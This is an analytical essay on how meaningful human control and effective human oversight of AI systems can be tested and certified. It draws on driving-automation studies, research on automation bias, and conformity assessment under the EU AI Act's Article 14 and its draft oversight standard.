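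As a remedy, Baum and colleagues propose that the person in charge write down the agent's purposes, its limits, the considerations it should weigh and the situations in which it must hand back to a human. She then reviews what the agent did over a period and revises the document. They do not expect the document ever to be complete. For example, a rule that the secretary may decline unsolicited requests from journalists fails when a long-standing collaborator writes in as a journalist. An assessor can check that the document exists and that someone revises it, and can test the agent against the current version. A successful test would show that the system tracks the reasons its owner has written down so far.

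Tracking also does not establish who has control. The philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp argues that a system should respond to the reasons that bear on a decision, whether or not they motivate its operator. Some of these reasons may apply to everyone, as a reason to avoid needless harm arguably does. A system that responds to a reason everyone shares is not responding to any particular person, so tracking alone could not identify who is responsible. Baum and colleagues answer that reasons apply to people through their roles, as the duty to supervise students falls to the head of the group. They accept that their account therefore covers only cases where someone holds such a role. An assessor would have to identify that person before testing tracking.

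Tracing is easier to establish, but also easier to lose. An examiner can question the head of recruitment for an hour and learn a good deal about what she understands. If she resigns and nobody else at the firm understands the tool, tracing fails on the day she leaves, even though the software, the log and the reviewers haven't changed. If each person who understands the tool has a 20% chance of leaving within a year, a firm with one such person has a 20% chance of losing tracing before an annual renewal. A firm with two, who leave independently of each other, has a 4% chance of losing both. A certificate could therefore reasonably require a deputy who also understands the tool.

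A large organisation may struggle to find even one person with the full understanding. Gaube and colleagues think that oversight often has to be spread across several people. In a hospital, a senior radiologist may recognise wrong diagnoses, a safety officer may notice that the model is getting worse, and its developers may know why. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues refer to the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to an outcome that it becomes unclear who answers for it. If the radiologist, safety officer and developers share what they know, the hospital may oversee its model well even though none of them could explain the whole system. An assessor who applied the tracing condition strictly would still have to refuse the certificate, unless one of them learned enough from the others to answer for the whole system.

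### A complete list, and its price

Sterz and colleagues offer a list that they present as complete. They hold that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if that person has:

- causal power, the ability to change what the system does or what follows from it;
- epistemic access, enough knowledge of the situation to recognise a risk and know what would reduce it;
- self-control, the ability to choose a course of action and carry it out, which a bored or exhausted person may lack;
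- fitting intentions, such as wanting to reduce the risk while giving proper weight to other people's interests.

On their account, a person with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for the outcome. People have meaningful human control when others can properly hold them responsible, so these three conditions look like the jointly sufficient set that the Delft researchers did not supply.

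The list is complete because of how Sterz and colleagues word it. They define epistemic access as "sufficient knowledge" of the decision situation, and causal power as the power to establish a "sufficient causal connection" to the relevant part of the world. What counts as sufficient depends on the context, and they intentionally leave open how much is enough in a given case. An assessor therefore cannot confirm epistemic access by examining a reviewer in a classroom, because the same reviewer may know enough about a file after twenty minutes and too little after three. Because the conditions describe a person in a situation, they can together suffice for control, but nobody can check them one part at a time.

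Product tests are even less able to verify fitting intentions. Sterz and colleagues describe a racist who oversees a university admissions system and deliberately overrides high rankings for people of colour. This person can change the rankings, understands them and acts with full self-control. Intentions can also go wrong without malice. A manager who must both invite only the best candidates and correct unfairness in the rankings may neglect the second duty when it seems to conflict with the first.

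Unlike control, effective oversight requires fitting intentions. On the Delft account, a commander who knowingly uses an unlawful weapon can have it under control, but Sterz and colleagues would not call her an effective overseer. The racist likewise controls the admissions, in that others can properly hold him responsible for them. If the public expects a certificate of human control to mean that someone is trying to prevent harm, it expects more than control in the Delft sense requires.

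Testing people as they work can detect some effects of bad intentions. An assessor could plant 40 wrong scores that harm applicants from one group and 40 that harm applicants from another. A reviewer who corrects 38 of the first set and 20 of the second has shown a bias, whether or not it is deliberate. But a reviewer who suspects a test can behave well until it ends. Designers cannot rule out ill will either, though *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops and theories of work design, suggests that satisfying and motivating work could make suitable intentions more likely.

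### Testing the parts and testing the whole

Human control emerges from how the parts of a system work together, so an assessor cannot infer it from findings about each part alone. The example of the 12 errors supports this. But she may still be able to test the whole arrangement before anybody relies on it. A trial with the real tool, the real reviewers and 150 files a day would have shown the 12 errors.

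Researchers already test components together. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* studies drivers with driving automation, and Chatrath and colleagues test an agent with its oversight policy. Leveson's argument that safety is emergent is also compatible with testing the system as a whole.

People who think control arises only in use have a good reply: a test is informative only if it resembles actual use. Some systems are easier to test realistically than others. In the medical audits, the agent finished each case before the policy decided whether a person should look at it, so Chatrath and colleagues could run each agent once and try many policies on the saved results. If people intervene while the agent is working, they change what it does next, so testers have to run or simulate every policy separately. Comparing ten policies on 375 cases would then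 take 3,750 supervised runs, instead of the 375 runs that were enough before.

AI agents that choose their own steps are even harder to test. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), nobody can list all the sequences of actions an agent might take, because its makers design it to work across many uses without detailed instructions. Testing these sequences also costs much more than testing single answers, and most organisations that use agents cannot afford reliable coverage. A whole-system test can therefore support a certificate for six reviewers with one task, but it provides much weaker support for certifying an agent that handles whatever arrives in someone's inbox.

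Defenders of certification from parts reply that inspectors have never needed to prove their list is complete, because they can lengthen it after each failure, as the US forces did after the Black Hawk shootdown. This works where failures are visible, and everyone knew within hours that two helicopters had been lost. But when reviewers miss a wrong score in hiring, nobody notices, so an inspector could use the same inadequate list for years unless managers re-check a random sample of approved files.

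### Whether each property is necessary

The case for refusing a certificate depends on each property being necessary, and the method the Delft researchers used to arrive at the four does not show that they are. They began with tracking and tracing, brainstormed solutions that would help achieve them, and grouped the ideas into themes. This is a sensible way to find properties that promote control, but showing that control is impossible without one of them takes a further argument, because there may be other ways to achieve it.

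Suppose a farmer builds a small weeding robot and runs it in her own field. She knows exactly what it can do and stays within reach of the switch, but she has never written down the moral limits of its use and keeps no records. If the robot damaged a neighbour's crop, it would be easy to hold her responsible. She seems to have the robot under meaningful human control without an explicit moral domain or an inspectable trail from its actions to her decisions.

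Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues could reply that the farmer does have a moral domain in her head, and that their claim is about design. A company that sells 10,000 robots to strangers cannot rely on what one person knows, so it has to make the limits and the links explicit. On this reading, control can exist without explicit limits and links, but they are necessary for showing it to an outsider.

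The requirement that people can act on their responsibility holds up better, provided the assessor does not require them to act at the last moment. The operator of a loitering munition that cannot be recalled has no ability to intervene after launch, but she may have had the relevant ability and authority when she chose the place, the time and the type of target. An assessor who refused a certificate only because there was no stop button would be treating one means of control as a necessary condition for control.

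Compatible representations seem necessary in some minimal form, since a driver who believes the car is steering when it is not cannot be controlling it. The amount of agreement needed varies with the task. The farmer's robot needs no representation of her, while a car that hands control to its driver at 108 km/h needs a good estimate of whether the driver is ready.

A certifier may still refuse an organisation that keeps no records, because conformity assessment requires the organisation to demonstrate control. The owner of a family firm who watches every interview herself may control her hiring completely and have no document to prove it. If an assessor turns her down, the report should state only that the firm has not shown control, because missing records are not evidence that it lacks control.

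## What tests with human operators show

An organisation that keeps no records can still let an assessor watch its operators work. Researchers have begun to study meaningful human control this way, mostly with drivers, using arrangements that would pass an inspection on paper.

### Two ways of sharing a steering wheel

In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) put 24 drivers in a simulator and made the automation fail. Each driver wore a virtual reality headset and had a motorised steering wheel but no pedals. The car travelled at a fixed 50 km/h along a two-lane country road and had to overtake slower vehicles with traffic coming the other way. Each run covered about 1.4 kilometres and took under two minutes.

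After four practice runs and one run of manual driving, each driver completed eight runs with automated steering. In all eight, the car steered into the path of a motorcyclist without warning, as if its sensors had missed the motorcycle, and would have hit it if the driver had not intervened. All the drivers held licences and could override the steering at any moment. They had been told that the system might cause collisions and that they had to step in when it behaved unsafely.

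Four of the runs used haptic shared control, in which the driver and the automation both push on the wheel, so the driver can feel the automation steering. The other four used traded control, in which only one of them steers at a time. When the driver pushes hard enough, the automation's force drops to zero, and it returns gradually once she has stopped pushing for more than a second. The table gives differences in standard deviations, a measure of how much the runs varied.

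| Measure | Expected under shared control | Found under shared control |
|---|---|---|
| Reaction to the failure | Faster | Faster, by 1.33 |
| Shortest time to collision with the motorcycle | Longer | Longer, by 0.35 |
| Strongest push on the wheel | Weaker | Weaker, by 0.57 |
| Number of takeovers | More | More, by 1.37 |
| Steering conflict (driver and automation pushing against each other) | Less | No clear difference |
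| Steering corrections, smoothness, distance from the planned path | Fewer, smoother, further | No clear difference |

Time to collision is how long the car and motorcycle would take to collide if both kept their speed and direction. George and colleagues compared these times, not the number of crashes. Of the four differences they found, this one matters most for safety but has the weakest support (p = 0.03). If shared control made no real difference to any of eight independent measures, the chance that at least one would still be significant at the usual 5% level is about one in three. Part of the gap in reaction times and takeovers may also arise because the researchers detected a driver's response differently in the two modes.

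Even so, the same people responded differently to the same failure when engineers changed how the wheel worked. Steering designs also differ between carmakers. Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2025) note in *Design intent gets lost in translation* that, at the time of their study, Ford and Nissan kept lane-centring on when the driver steered within the lane, but Tesla and General Motors did not. A driver's test result in a Ford may therefore be poor evidence of how she would perform in a Tesla.

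### Feeling in control and being in control

After each automated run, the drivers rated seven statements from 1 to 10. Five covered three of the four Delft properties: compatible representations, the ability and authority to act, and a link to a person aware of being responsible. The other two covered safety and trust. George and colleagues left out the fourth property, the moral operational design domain, because both modes had the same one. Drivers tended to rate shared control higher for control, understanding the car, working together with it, safety and trust. The researchers had not predicted these differences and treat them as leads for later studies.

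Drivers who reacted later to the failure tended to report more control, the opposite of what George and colleagues expected. They doubt that complacency explains this, because shared control produced both faster reactions and higher ratings. But the link between slow reactions and high ratings appeared after they had allowed for the mode, so drivers could still be complacent within either one. They also suggest that a late reaction requires a bigger correction, which may feel more like control. Either way, an assessor who relied on the ratings would tend to favour the slower drivers.

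The drivers also felt that the car understood them better when there was less steering conflict. But the automation followed a fixed path and had no model of the driver. A questionnaire could therefore suggest that a car and its driver have compatible representations even when the car has no representation of the driver, and a manufacturer could improve the result by making the wheel gentler.

Drivers rated their responsibility as high in both modes. George and colleagues conclude that telling drivers they were responsible was enough to make them feel it, even though the design may have limited their ability to act. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid*, Beckers, Siebert and colleagues (2022) found that other people also put most of the blame on the driver, while recognising that the driver was less able to prevent the crash.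 So neither feeling responsible nor being blamed shows that a driver had the ability responsibility requires.

George and colleagues are open about how little their study can establish about drivers in general. The participants were 23 to 36 years old, came mostly from the university, and often had little experience of automated cars. They were in no physical danger and could not brake. The questions covered whether drivers felt responsible, but not whether an investigator could trace an outcome to a person. Each participant drove for about 14 minutes in the main experiment, too little time for habits to form. The researchers present the results mainly as a trial of their method, which has six steps. At the hiring firm, these might look like this:

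1. Find a situation in which the person's reasons and the machine's behaviour may conflict. For example, the tool marks down a hesitant speaker for a job that involves no speaking.
2. Choose the relevant properties, such as the reviewers' ability and authority to correct the score.
3. Decide which perceptions to ask about. After each file, the assessor might ask whether the reviewer felt able to change the score.
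4. Choose objective measures and predict how they relate to the answers. Reviewers who feel more able to change scores should correct more of the wrong ones.
5. Run the test and analyse the results.
6. If necessary, revise the questions and measures in light of the reviewers' comments.

The firm would learn whether its confident reviewers are also its accurate ones, but the method has no pass mark, so the firm would not learn how accurate they must be. George and colleagues suggest that manufacturers could submit such results as evidence when seeking approval for a car, and that licensing bodies could use similar tests for drivers and remote operators. They warn that a test with badly designed automation would measure how well people cope with bad design rather than their competence.

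### Drivers on real roads

Interviews can cover months of ordinary use, though they depend on what drivers notice and admit. In *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems*, Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2025) analysed 99 interviews with Tesla users, excluding four in German to avoid translation errors. The drivers used Autopilot, Full Self-Driving Beta, or both. Tesla warned users that the beta software "may do the wrong thing at the worst time".

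To assess tracking, Suryana and colleagues searched the transcripts for descriptions of four safety features. They checked whether each feature worked as Tesla described and whether the driver felt safe with it. Blind-spot monitoring and lane-keeping passed both checks in more than 80% of mentions. Emergency braking and collision warnings were less consistent. One driver credited emergency braking with preventing a crash, while others described the car braking for no reason or failing to react to a piece of wood on the road.

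The interviews revealed no case in which a feature failed and the driver still felt safe with it. They were very unlikely to reveal one, because a driver who doesn't notice that the car missed a hazard can't report it. Override logs miss such failures for the same reason.

To assess tracing, Suryana and colleagues asked whether drivers knew the rules, could correct the car, and accepted responsibility for it. In interviews, 39 drivers mentioned keeping both hands on the wheel and 13 mentioned keeping only one there, but the figures don't show what the remaining drivers did. Twenty-eight said their readiness to intervene depended on the software. Drivers were generally more alert with the beta, which they trusted less, and more relaxed with Autopilot on motorways. One driver rested his hands under the wheel and jiggled it whenever the car prompted him.

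Suryana and colleagues conclude that the two systems "do not fully satisfy" the requirements of meaningful human control. The evidence that drivers' attention varies is strong, but the conclusion about tracing depends on whose understanding counts. The researchers examined only the drivers, because Tesla makes them responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require at least one person to have the right understanding, and that person could be an engineer at Tesla.

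Direct observation can show behavior that drivers may not report. Gershon, Haus and colleagues (2025), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, observed 14 people during their first month with Autopilot. The drivers learned the sequence of the car's attention reminders and found periods in which they could do other things. A test of the reminders on the first day would have missed this behavior because the drivers had not yet learned the sequence.

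In the doctoral thesis *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, Suryana (2026) finds that driving data can capture parts of tracking but that tracing "cannot be inferred from behaviour alone". In a proposition published with the thesis, Suryana argues that operators keep feeling responsible only if they continuously perceive the situation as potentially hazardous. If that is right, a car that feels safe will weaken its driver's sense of responsibility, even if her training record is good.

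### Measuring control over moral decisions

Some researchers have tried to measure control over particular moral choices. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2024), in *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting*, consider a robot that helps firefighters search burning buildings. The robot passes its operator morally sensitive decisions, such as whether to risk firefighters' lives to reach a victim, and makes the rest itself. The operator can also take over any decision the robot has kept.

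Verhagen and colleagues did not test operators. They held a focus group with five experts on how to measure control, and proposed recording operators' responses during and after simulations and then interviewing them about their reasons. They also suggest sorting an operator's responses to the decisions the robot has kept into four kinds:

| | Operator takes the decision back | Operator leaves it to the robot |
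|---|---|---|
| The decision is morally sensitive | Hit | Miss |
| The decision is not morally sensitive | False alarm | Correct rejection |

An assessor needs both the hit rate and the rate of false alarms, where an operator takes back a routine decision. Suppose the robot wrongly keeps 10 sensitive decisions and rightly keeps 90 routine ones. One operator takes back 9 of the sensitive decisions and 3 of the routine ones, while another takes back 9 of the sensitive decisions and 45 of the routine ones. Both have a hit rate of 90%, but the second seems much less able to tell sensitive decisions from routine ones. Verhagen and colleagues consider false alarms less problematic than misses. They also recognise that overloaded operators can miss moral decisions, so a high rate of false alarms may lead to misses later. Scoring operators this way also requires someone to settle which decisions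 are morally sensitive, and people may disagree about that.

Other researchers have tried measures of this kind on participants. Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) asked people to play physicians prioritising patients during a pandemic, with too few resources and many patients arriving quickly. They compared three ways of dividing the work with an AI system, and proposed separate measures of subjective, normative and moral control. Verhagen and colleagues describe an earlier scheme that likewise separates feeling in control from following ethical guidelines and from acting on moral values. A single score could fail to show that a physician feels in control while breaking the hospital's rules. However, the participants were role-playing and did not have to tell real families that no bed was available.

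### Why rare errors are easy to miss

In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures resembling X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2007 that when targets were rare, searchers became less willing to say they had found one, but no worse at telling targets from other objects. A simple model shows how this could affect a hiring reviewer. Suppose each file gives her a level of suspicion, x, that is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 for correct scores and 3 for wrong ones. She changes a score when x exceeds a cut-off.

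If a share p of scores is wrong, she makes the fewest mistakes by setting the cut-off where a file is equally likely to be right or wrong. At that point, p times the height of the curve for wrong scores equals (1 − p) times the height of the curve for correct ones. Taking logarithms gives 3x − 4.5 = ln((1 − p)/p), so:

cut-off = 1.5 + ln((1 − p)/p) ÷ 3

| Share of scores that are wrong | Cut-off | Wrong scores she corrects | Correct scores she changes |
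|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.50 | 93% | 6.7% |
| 10% | 2.23 | 78% | 1.3% |
| 5% | 2.48 | 70% | 0.7% |
| 2% | 2.80 | 58% | 0.3% |

The reviewer's ability to recognise wrong scores is the same in every row. As wrong scores become rarer, most of her suspicions are false alarms, so she sets a higher cut-off for changing a score and corrects a smaller share of the errors. If an assessor planted enough errors to raise their share from 2% to 5%, she would catch 70% during the test and 58% afterwards. If her manager penalised every changed score, she would set the cut-off higher still and catch even fewer.

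Planting errors at the natural rate avoids this problem but makes the test very slow. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* gives an example in which a natural sample of 100 items contains only two defects, so missing one changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. The alternative is to include more defects and weight the results to match the natural mix. This suits software that grades each item separately, but it works less well for people, because the mix affects how they judge each item and weighting cannot undo that.

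In the 2007 experiments, short sessions with frequent targets and full feedback also helped searchers keep a better cut-off when they returned to rare targets without feedback. A hiring firm could run similar sessions every week, but it would have to check that they helped, because judging interviews is different from searching pictures. If they did help, the firm's certificate should require the sessions to continue.

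George and colleagues made the automation fail in every automated run of the driving experiment, far more often than it would in normal use. A driver who expects a failure every two minutes is probably readier than one who has had no trouble for a year. Each driver also faced only eight failures. By the reasoning behind the 3/n bound, even a driver who avoided all eight collisions could have a true miss rate as high as about 31%.

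### People who check AI output

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Green found that the policies assume people can provide this oversight, although the evidence suggests that they often cannot. The policies can therefore make faulty algorithms look acceptable and shift responsibility onto the staff who use them. Green proposed requiring an agency to justify using an algorithm, give evidence that its form of oversight works, and let the public review that case before going ahead.

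In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. Working together tended to improve results where people were better than the AI, and to worsen them where the AI was better. The experiments measured the quality of the results rather than human control, but they are evidence against the common assumption that adding a reviewer always adds a safeguard.

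In a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors six written cases to diagnose, with the option of consulting recommendations from ChatGPT. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Those who received correct recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those who received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%.

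An assessor who inspected the training records would have found nothing wrong in either group. The trial shows that trained doctors could still be misled, even when half of the recommendations were wrong. If rarity affects doctors as it affected Wolfe's searchers, doctors would miss a larger share of errors when the AI is almost always right. The trial does not show that the training was useless, because it had no untrained group.

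Chatrath and colleagues assumed a success rate for reviewers in their medical audits. An experiment like Qazi's could measure that rate instead, provided it used the cases that the oversight policy would send to people and included errors at their real frequency.

### Whom the tests describe

Study volunteers may differ from the staff who do the job. A driver in a simulator knows someone is watching, has no other work to finish and will go home after 90 minutes, whereas a hiring reviewer at work may have a quota and a manager who dislikes delays. Recruiting experienced users helps but creates other gaps. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes interviews with 17 users of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, all with at least six months' active use, which excludes anyone who found supervising the car too difficult and gave up. The interviews Suryana and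 colleagues analysed have a similar limit, because Tesla chose its beta users partly by their safety scores.

An assessor can avoid some of these problems by testing the staff the certificate will cover, under their normal workload, after they have used the tool for several months.

### What the results mean for the three views

These results count most against certifying control from separate parts, because people's performance depended on the machine. Drivers' performance in the simulator changed with the steering mode, and doctors did worse when the recommendations contained errors. A failed test would still be a reason to refuse a certificate, since drivers who cannot react in time even when they expect a failure are unlikely to react in time on a quiet motorway.

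Some drivers relaxed on motorways, and others learned to work around the reminders. Nobody could have seen either habit on the first day, which supports the view that control exists only in use. But George and colleagues found differences between two steering designs in a 90-minute session, before anyone had taken either design onto a road. Tests before use can therefore reveal something about control, but not habits that take a month to form.

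The results fit a limited certificate better, because it covers named people working with a particular machine and expires. But none of these researchers followed the same operators from a test into ordinary service, so the results don't show how well a pass predicts later performance, which matters a great deal for renewal.

The hiring firm could start to fill that gap itself. It has each reviewer's results on the errors planted in March, and by September its random re-checks will show how many wrong scores the same reviewers approved in ordinary work. If the reviewers did worse in ordinary work, the firm should lower its claim to match the re-checks before asking for renewal.

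## What a conformity assessment can establish under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act does not specifically require the hiring firm to make that comparison. Its checks on human oversight fall mainly on the hiring tool's maker, which the Act calls the provider. Before the tool goes on sale, the provider must show that people will be able to oversee it. The hiring firm, which the Act calls the deployer, has separate duties that begin when it starts using the tool.

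Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, in intended use and in reasonably foreseeable misuse. The legal test is therefore effective oversight. The article does not mention meaningful human control, although *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) uses that phrase to summarise it.

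A hospital team could oversee a model effectively and still fail the tracing condition if none of its members understood the whole system. So even a perfect assessment under Article 14 would not certify control in the Delft sense.

### The route to market

A system can be high-risk because its purpose appears in Annex III, which includes hiring, education, credit scoring and law enforcement. It can also be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs outside assessment under the EU product laws listed in Annex I, as many medical devices do.

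These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, moved the start date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026), a compliance adviser's paper on liability for human oversight, gives 2 August 2028 as the new date for Annex I products. The recitals to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explain that late standards and slow national preparations had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

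The European Commission's *Article 43* page sets out the rules for who carries out the assessment. A notified body is an outside assessor that a member state designates for the task.

| Type of system | Who assesses it | Duties start |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III, points 2 to 8, including hiring | The provider alone | 2 December 2027 |
| Annex III, point 1 (biometrics) | The provider or a notified body, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or equivalent specifications; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
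| Products under Annex I | Whoever the product's own law requires | 2 August 2028 |

The hiring tool's provider therefore checks its own work. In ISO's vocabulary, it issues a declaration, and no independent body certifies anything. The Commission can later extend assessment by notified bodies to the other Annex III areas, after considering how well self-assessment protects people and whether there are enough assessors.

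When a notified body takes part, it examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation, as the European Commission's *Annex VII* page describes. The documentation must include an assessment of the oversight measures the system needs. The notified body can ask for more tests, and must run its own if the provider's tests do not satisfy it. It could therefore ask for an experiment with operators, but the Act does not specify when it should.

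Harmonised standards translate the Act's requirements into technical specifications. The European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC write them at the European Commission's request, and the Commission reviews each one before citing it in the EU's Official Journal. Once a standard is cited, the law presumes that a system complying with it meets the legal requirements it covers. According to the Commission, the authorities then bear the burden of proving that such a system does not conform.

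The Act lets a provider skip this process if it judges that its Annex III system poses no significant risk, for instance because the system is not meant to influence an assessment that a person has already completed. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) object in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that automation bias may lead people to rely on such a system anyway, and that it is difficult to prove the system had no influence. The hiring tool does not qualify for this exception because it profiles people, and the Act always classifies Annex III systems that do so as high-risk.

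### Article 14(4), item by item

Article 14(4) lists five things that overseers must be "enabled" to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". An assessor could look for evidence of each in the product, the documents, or among people at work. For the hiring tool, the evidence might look like this.

| Overseers must be able to | In the product | In documents | Only with people at work |
|---|---|---|---|
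| (a) understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it | Alerts and displays work | The instructions give known weaknesses and accuracy for different groups | Reviewers notice when the tool starts to go wrong |
| (b) remain aware of automation bias | Reminders appear on screen | The instructions include a warning | Reviewers still question the tool after months of use |
| (c) interpret the output correctly | Explanation tools run | The instructions define what a score means | Reviewers draw the right conclusion from a score |
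| (d) decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | A changed score changes the outcome | A written rule gives reviewers the authority | Reviewers change the scores they should |
| (e) intervene or stop the system | The stop function works | A procedure names who may use it | Somebody stops the tool in time |

The stop function is the easiest to check, but pressing the button is not enough, because Article 14 requires the system to halt "in a safe state". What counts as safe depends on the product. AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervisory agency, uses a smart insulin pump as a running example in its non-binding guide to the article. If stopping the software also stopped all insulin, the halt could harm the patient. An engineer can determine before the pump goes on sale whether it falls back to a basic dose, sounds an alarm or shuts off completely.

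An override is nearly as easy to test. But the article requires that overseers can depart from the output "in any particular situation", so they also need permission to use the override without being penalized. Only their employer can give them that, not the provider.

Understanding and interpretation depend more on documents, but the provider can test whether the documents work. Suppose the tool gives a candidate 62, meaning she scored higher than 62% of past applicants. Some recruiters may think she has a 62% chance of doing well in the job. The provider could give twenty recruiters the instructions, show them ten scores and ask what each one means. If half of them misinterpret the scores, the instructions have failed, even if they are complete.

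The requirement that reviewers be enabled to "remain aware" of automation bias is the hardest to assess, because of the word "remain". An assessor can confirm that the provider has printed a warning and programmed a reminder, but neither would show whether a reviewer still questions the tool after six months of nearly always seeing it be right. Laux and Ruschemeier know of no other EU law that names a cognitive bias or requires anyone to make a person aware of one. They also point out that awareness may be the wrong thing to require. Giving reviewers fewer files could reduce automation bias without making anyone more aware of it, and a reviewer who knows about the bias may still have no time to resist it.

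Bauer cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians used AI to help diagnose torn knee ligaments on scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made while using it. Bauer concludes that regulators can observe procedure, such as whether an employer trained its overseers, but procedure is "a poor proxy" for the ability to oversee.

Article 14(5) adds a requirement for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although EU or national law can lift this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Software can block any action until two people have confirmed the match, but it cannot easily show that the second person judged it independently. If each reviewer misses 30% of false matches, two independent reviewers will both miss 9%, but they will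 both miss 30% if the second always agrees with the first. In either case, the log will show two confirmations for each match they accept.

### Checklists and experiments

Buscemi and colleagues translate the Act's requirements into concrete activities for an assessor and label each one a control or a test. Controls concern process, including governance, documentation and organisational safeguards, while tests measure how a system behaves under specified conditions.

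They list seven activities for human oversight. The assessor confirms that an operator can take over at any time, assesses whether operators can supervise and intervene, and checks that the organisation has defined and documented its oversight. She also checks that users can give or withhold consent, set preferences, and switch AI functions on or off, and that tamper-evident logs record what the system did.

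Buscemi and colleagues class all seven as controls rather than tests. Their list for technical robustness also has seven entries, five of which are tests, including stress testing and simulated attacks. One of the two controls is the mechanism that hands over to a human when the system fails.

The label fits poorly in at least one case, since an assessor can hardly find out whether operators can supervise a system without watching some of them try. The seven activities also omit automation bias and the interpretation of outputs, and three of them concern users' choices, which Article 14 does not mention. Buscemi and colleagues offer their mapping as a reusable reference that is neither prescriptive nor exhaustive, and they consider controls and tests complementary. Still, a provider could complete the oversight list as written without measuring how well anyone oversees the system.

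*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes this choice as a continuum. At one end are checklists, with items such as "There is a stop button" or a statement that the overseer has received adequate training. At the other are experiments in which overseers monitor the system for a set time while researchers record whether the overseers detect bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override accurately.

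Checklists are inexpensive, and auditors already know how to use them. But a system may pass one even if its human oversight does not work, and no checklist can be complete. Langer and colleagues note that items could be added without limit, such as the overseer's skills or the longest permissible shift. It is also unclear how often assessors should repeat the check.

Experiments produce evidence that oversight works, but designing and interpreting them requires training in psychology or human-computer interaction. A result from one workplace may not hold in another, and a software update or a change of staff may require a new study. Comparing several designs properly may take many studies and a synthesis of their findings.

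Whether such a test is practical also depends on who has to run it. Suppose the hiring tool's provider wanted to test reviewers at 500 customers, using 80 planted errors per customer. At twenty minutes a file, that is about 13,300 hours of reviewing, or eight years' work for one person, and the provider might have to repeat it after each update. A single customer with six reviewers could run its own test in about four and a half hours per reviewer, but the provider is responsible for the conformity assessment and could not practically test every customer.

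Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods, for example by adding an experiment when a checklist's results are not clear enough. That rule would miss the cases that matter most, such as the firm that allows one minute per candidate, which would clearly pass the checklist. A better reason to add an experiment would be that much depends on the overseer. If the provider's safety argument relies on reviewers catching three-quarters of the tool's errors, somebody should measure whether they do, even if the system passes the checklist.

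Some obstacles affect both methods. Fairness has several definitions that no system can satisfy all at once, so an assessor may not know which outputs the overseer should have caught. What overseers need also varies with the work. Langer and colleagues expect someone supervising an automated vehicle to need sustained vigilance, and someone overseeing hiring to need training in ethical reasoning.

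### The draft standard on human oversight

Much therefore depends on what the harmonised standard for Article 14 will require. In February 2026, a single draft covered human oversight, logging and transparency, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). By July, *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, listed a separate draft for each, with prEN 18229-3 covering oversight. The German standards body DIN published that draft on 7 August 2026, with a public enquiry open until 7 October, according to its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) page.

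The published table of contents lists the topics, but its headings do not show whether a clause is a requirement or a recommendation. Under risk management, DIN lists the "reaction timeframe", cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, overload and conflict, and a review of who is assigned to oversight. It then lists three categories of measure: retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. Separate clauses cover measures that deployers implement, including the conditions for relying on them and limits on the remaining risk.

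These topics are closer to the problems of real oversight than the seven controls. The motorway example, for instance, depended on the driver's time to react. A clause on infeasible intervention also covers automated decisions that take effect before anyone can step in. It would matter a great deal whether the standard then requires stronger safeguards or lets a provider only document the difficulty.

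The draft has two clauses on automation bias, one on awareness and one on testing. The testing clause goes beyond the wording of Article 14(4)(b). But both clauses and the start of the next topic fall on one page of a draft of about 30 pages, so they can contain little detail about whom to test, for how long, or what result is good enough. The draft is also limited in what it can do about the workplace, because it is primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, according to the *AI trustworthiness framework* page of BSI, the British standards body.

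A draft standard confers no presumption of conformity until CEN and CENELEC adopt it and the Commission then reviews and cites it. In October 2025 the two organisations agreed to speed up their work so that the AI Act standards would be available by the end of 2026. Under CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, if an enquiry ends positively and they skip the final vote, they leave the comments for the next version. Even a valid objection that the testing clause is too weak could then have no effect on the first edition.

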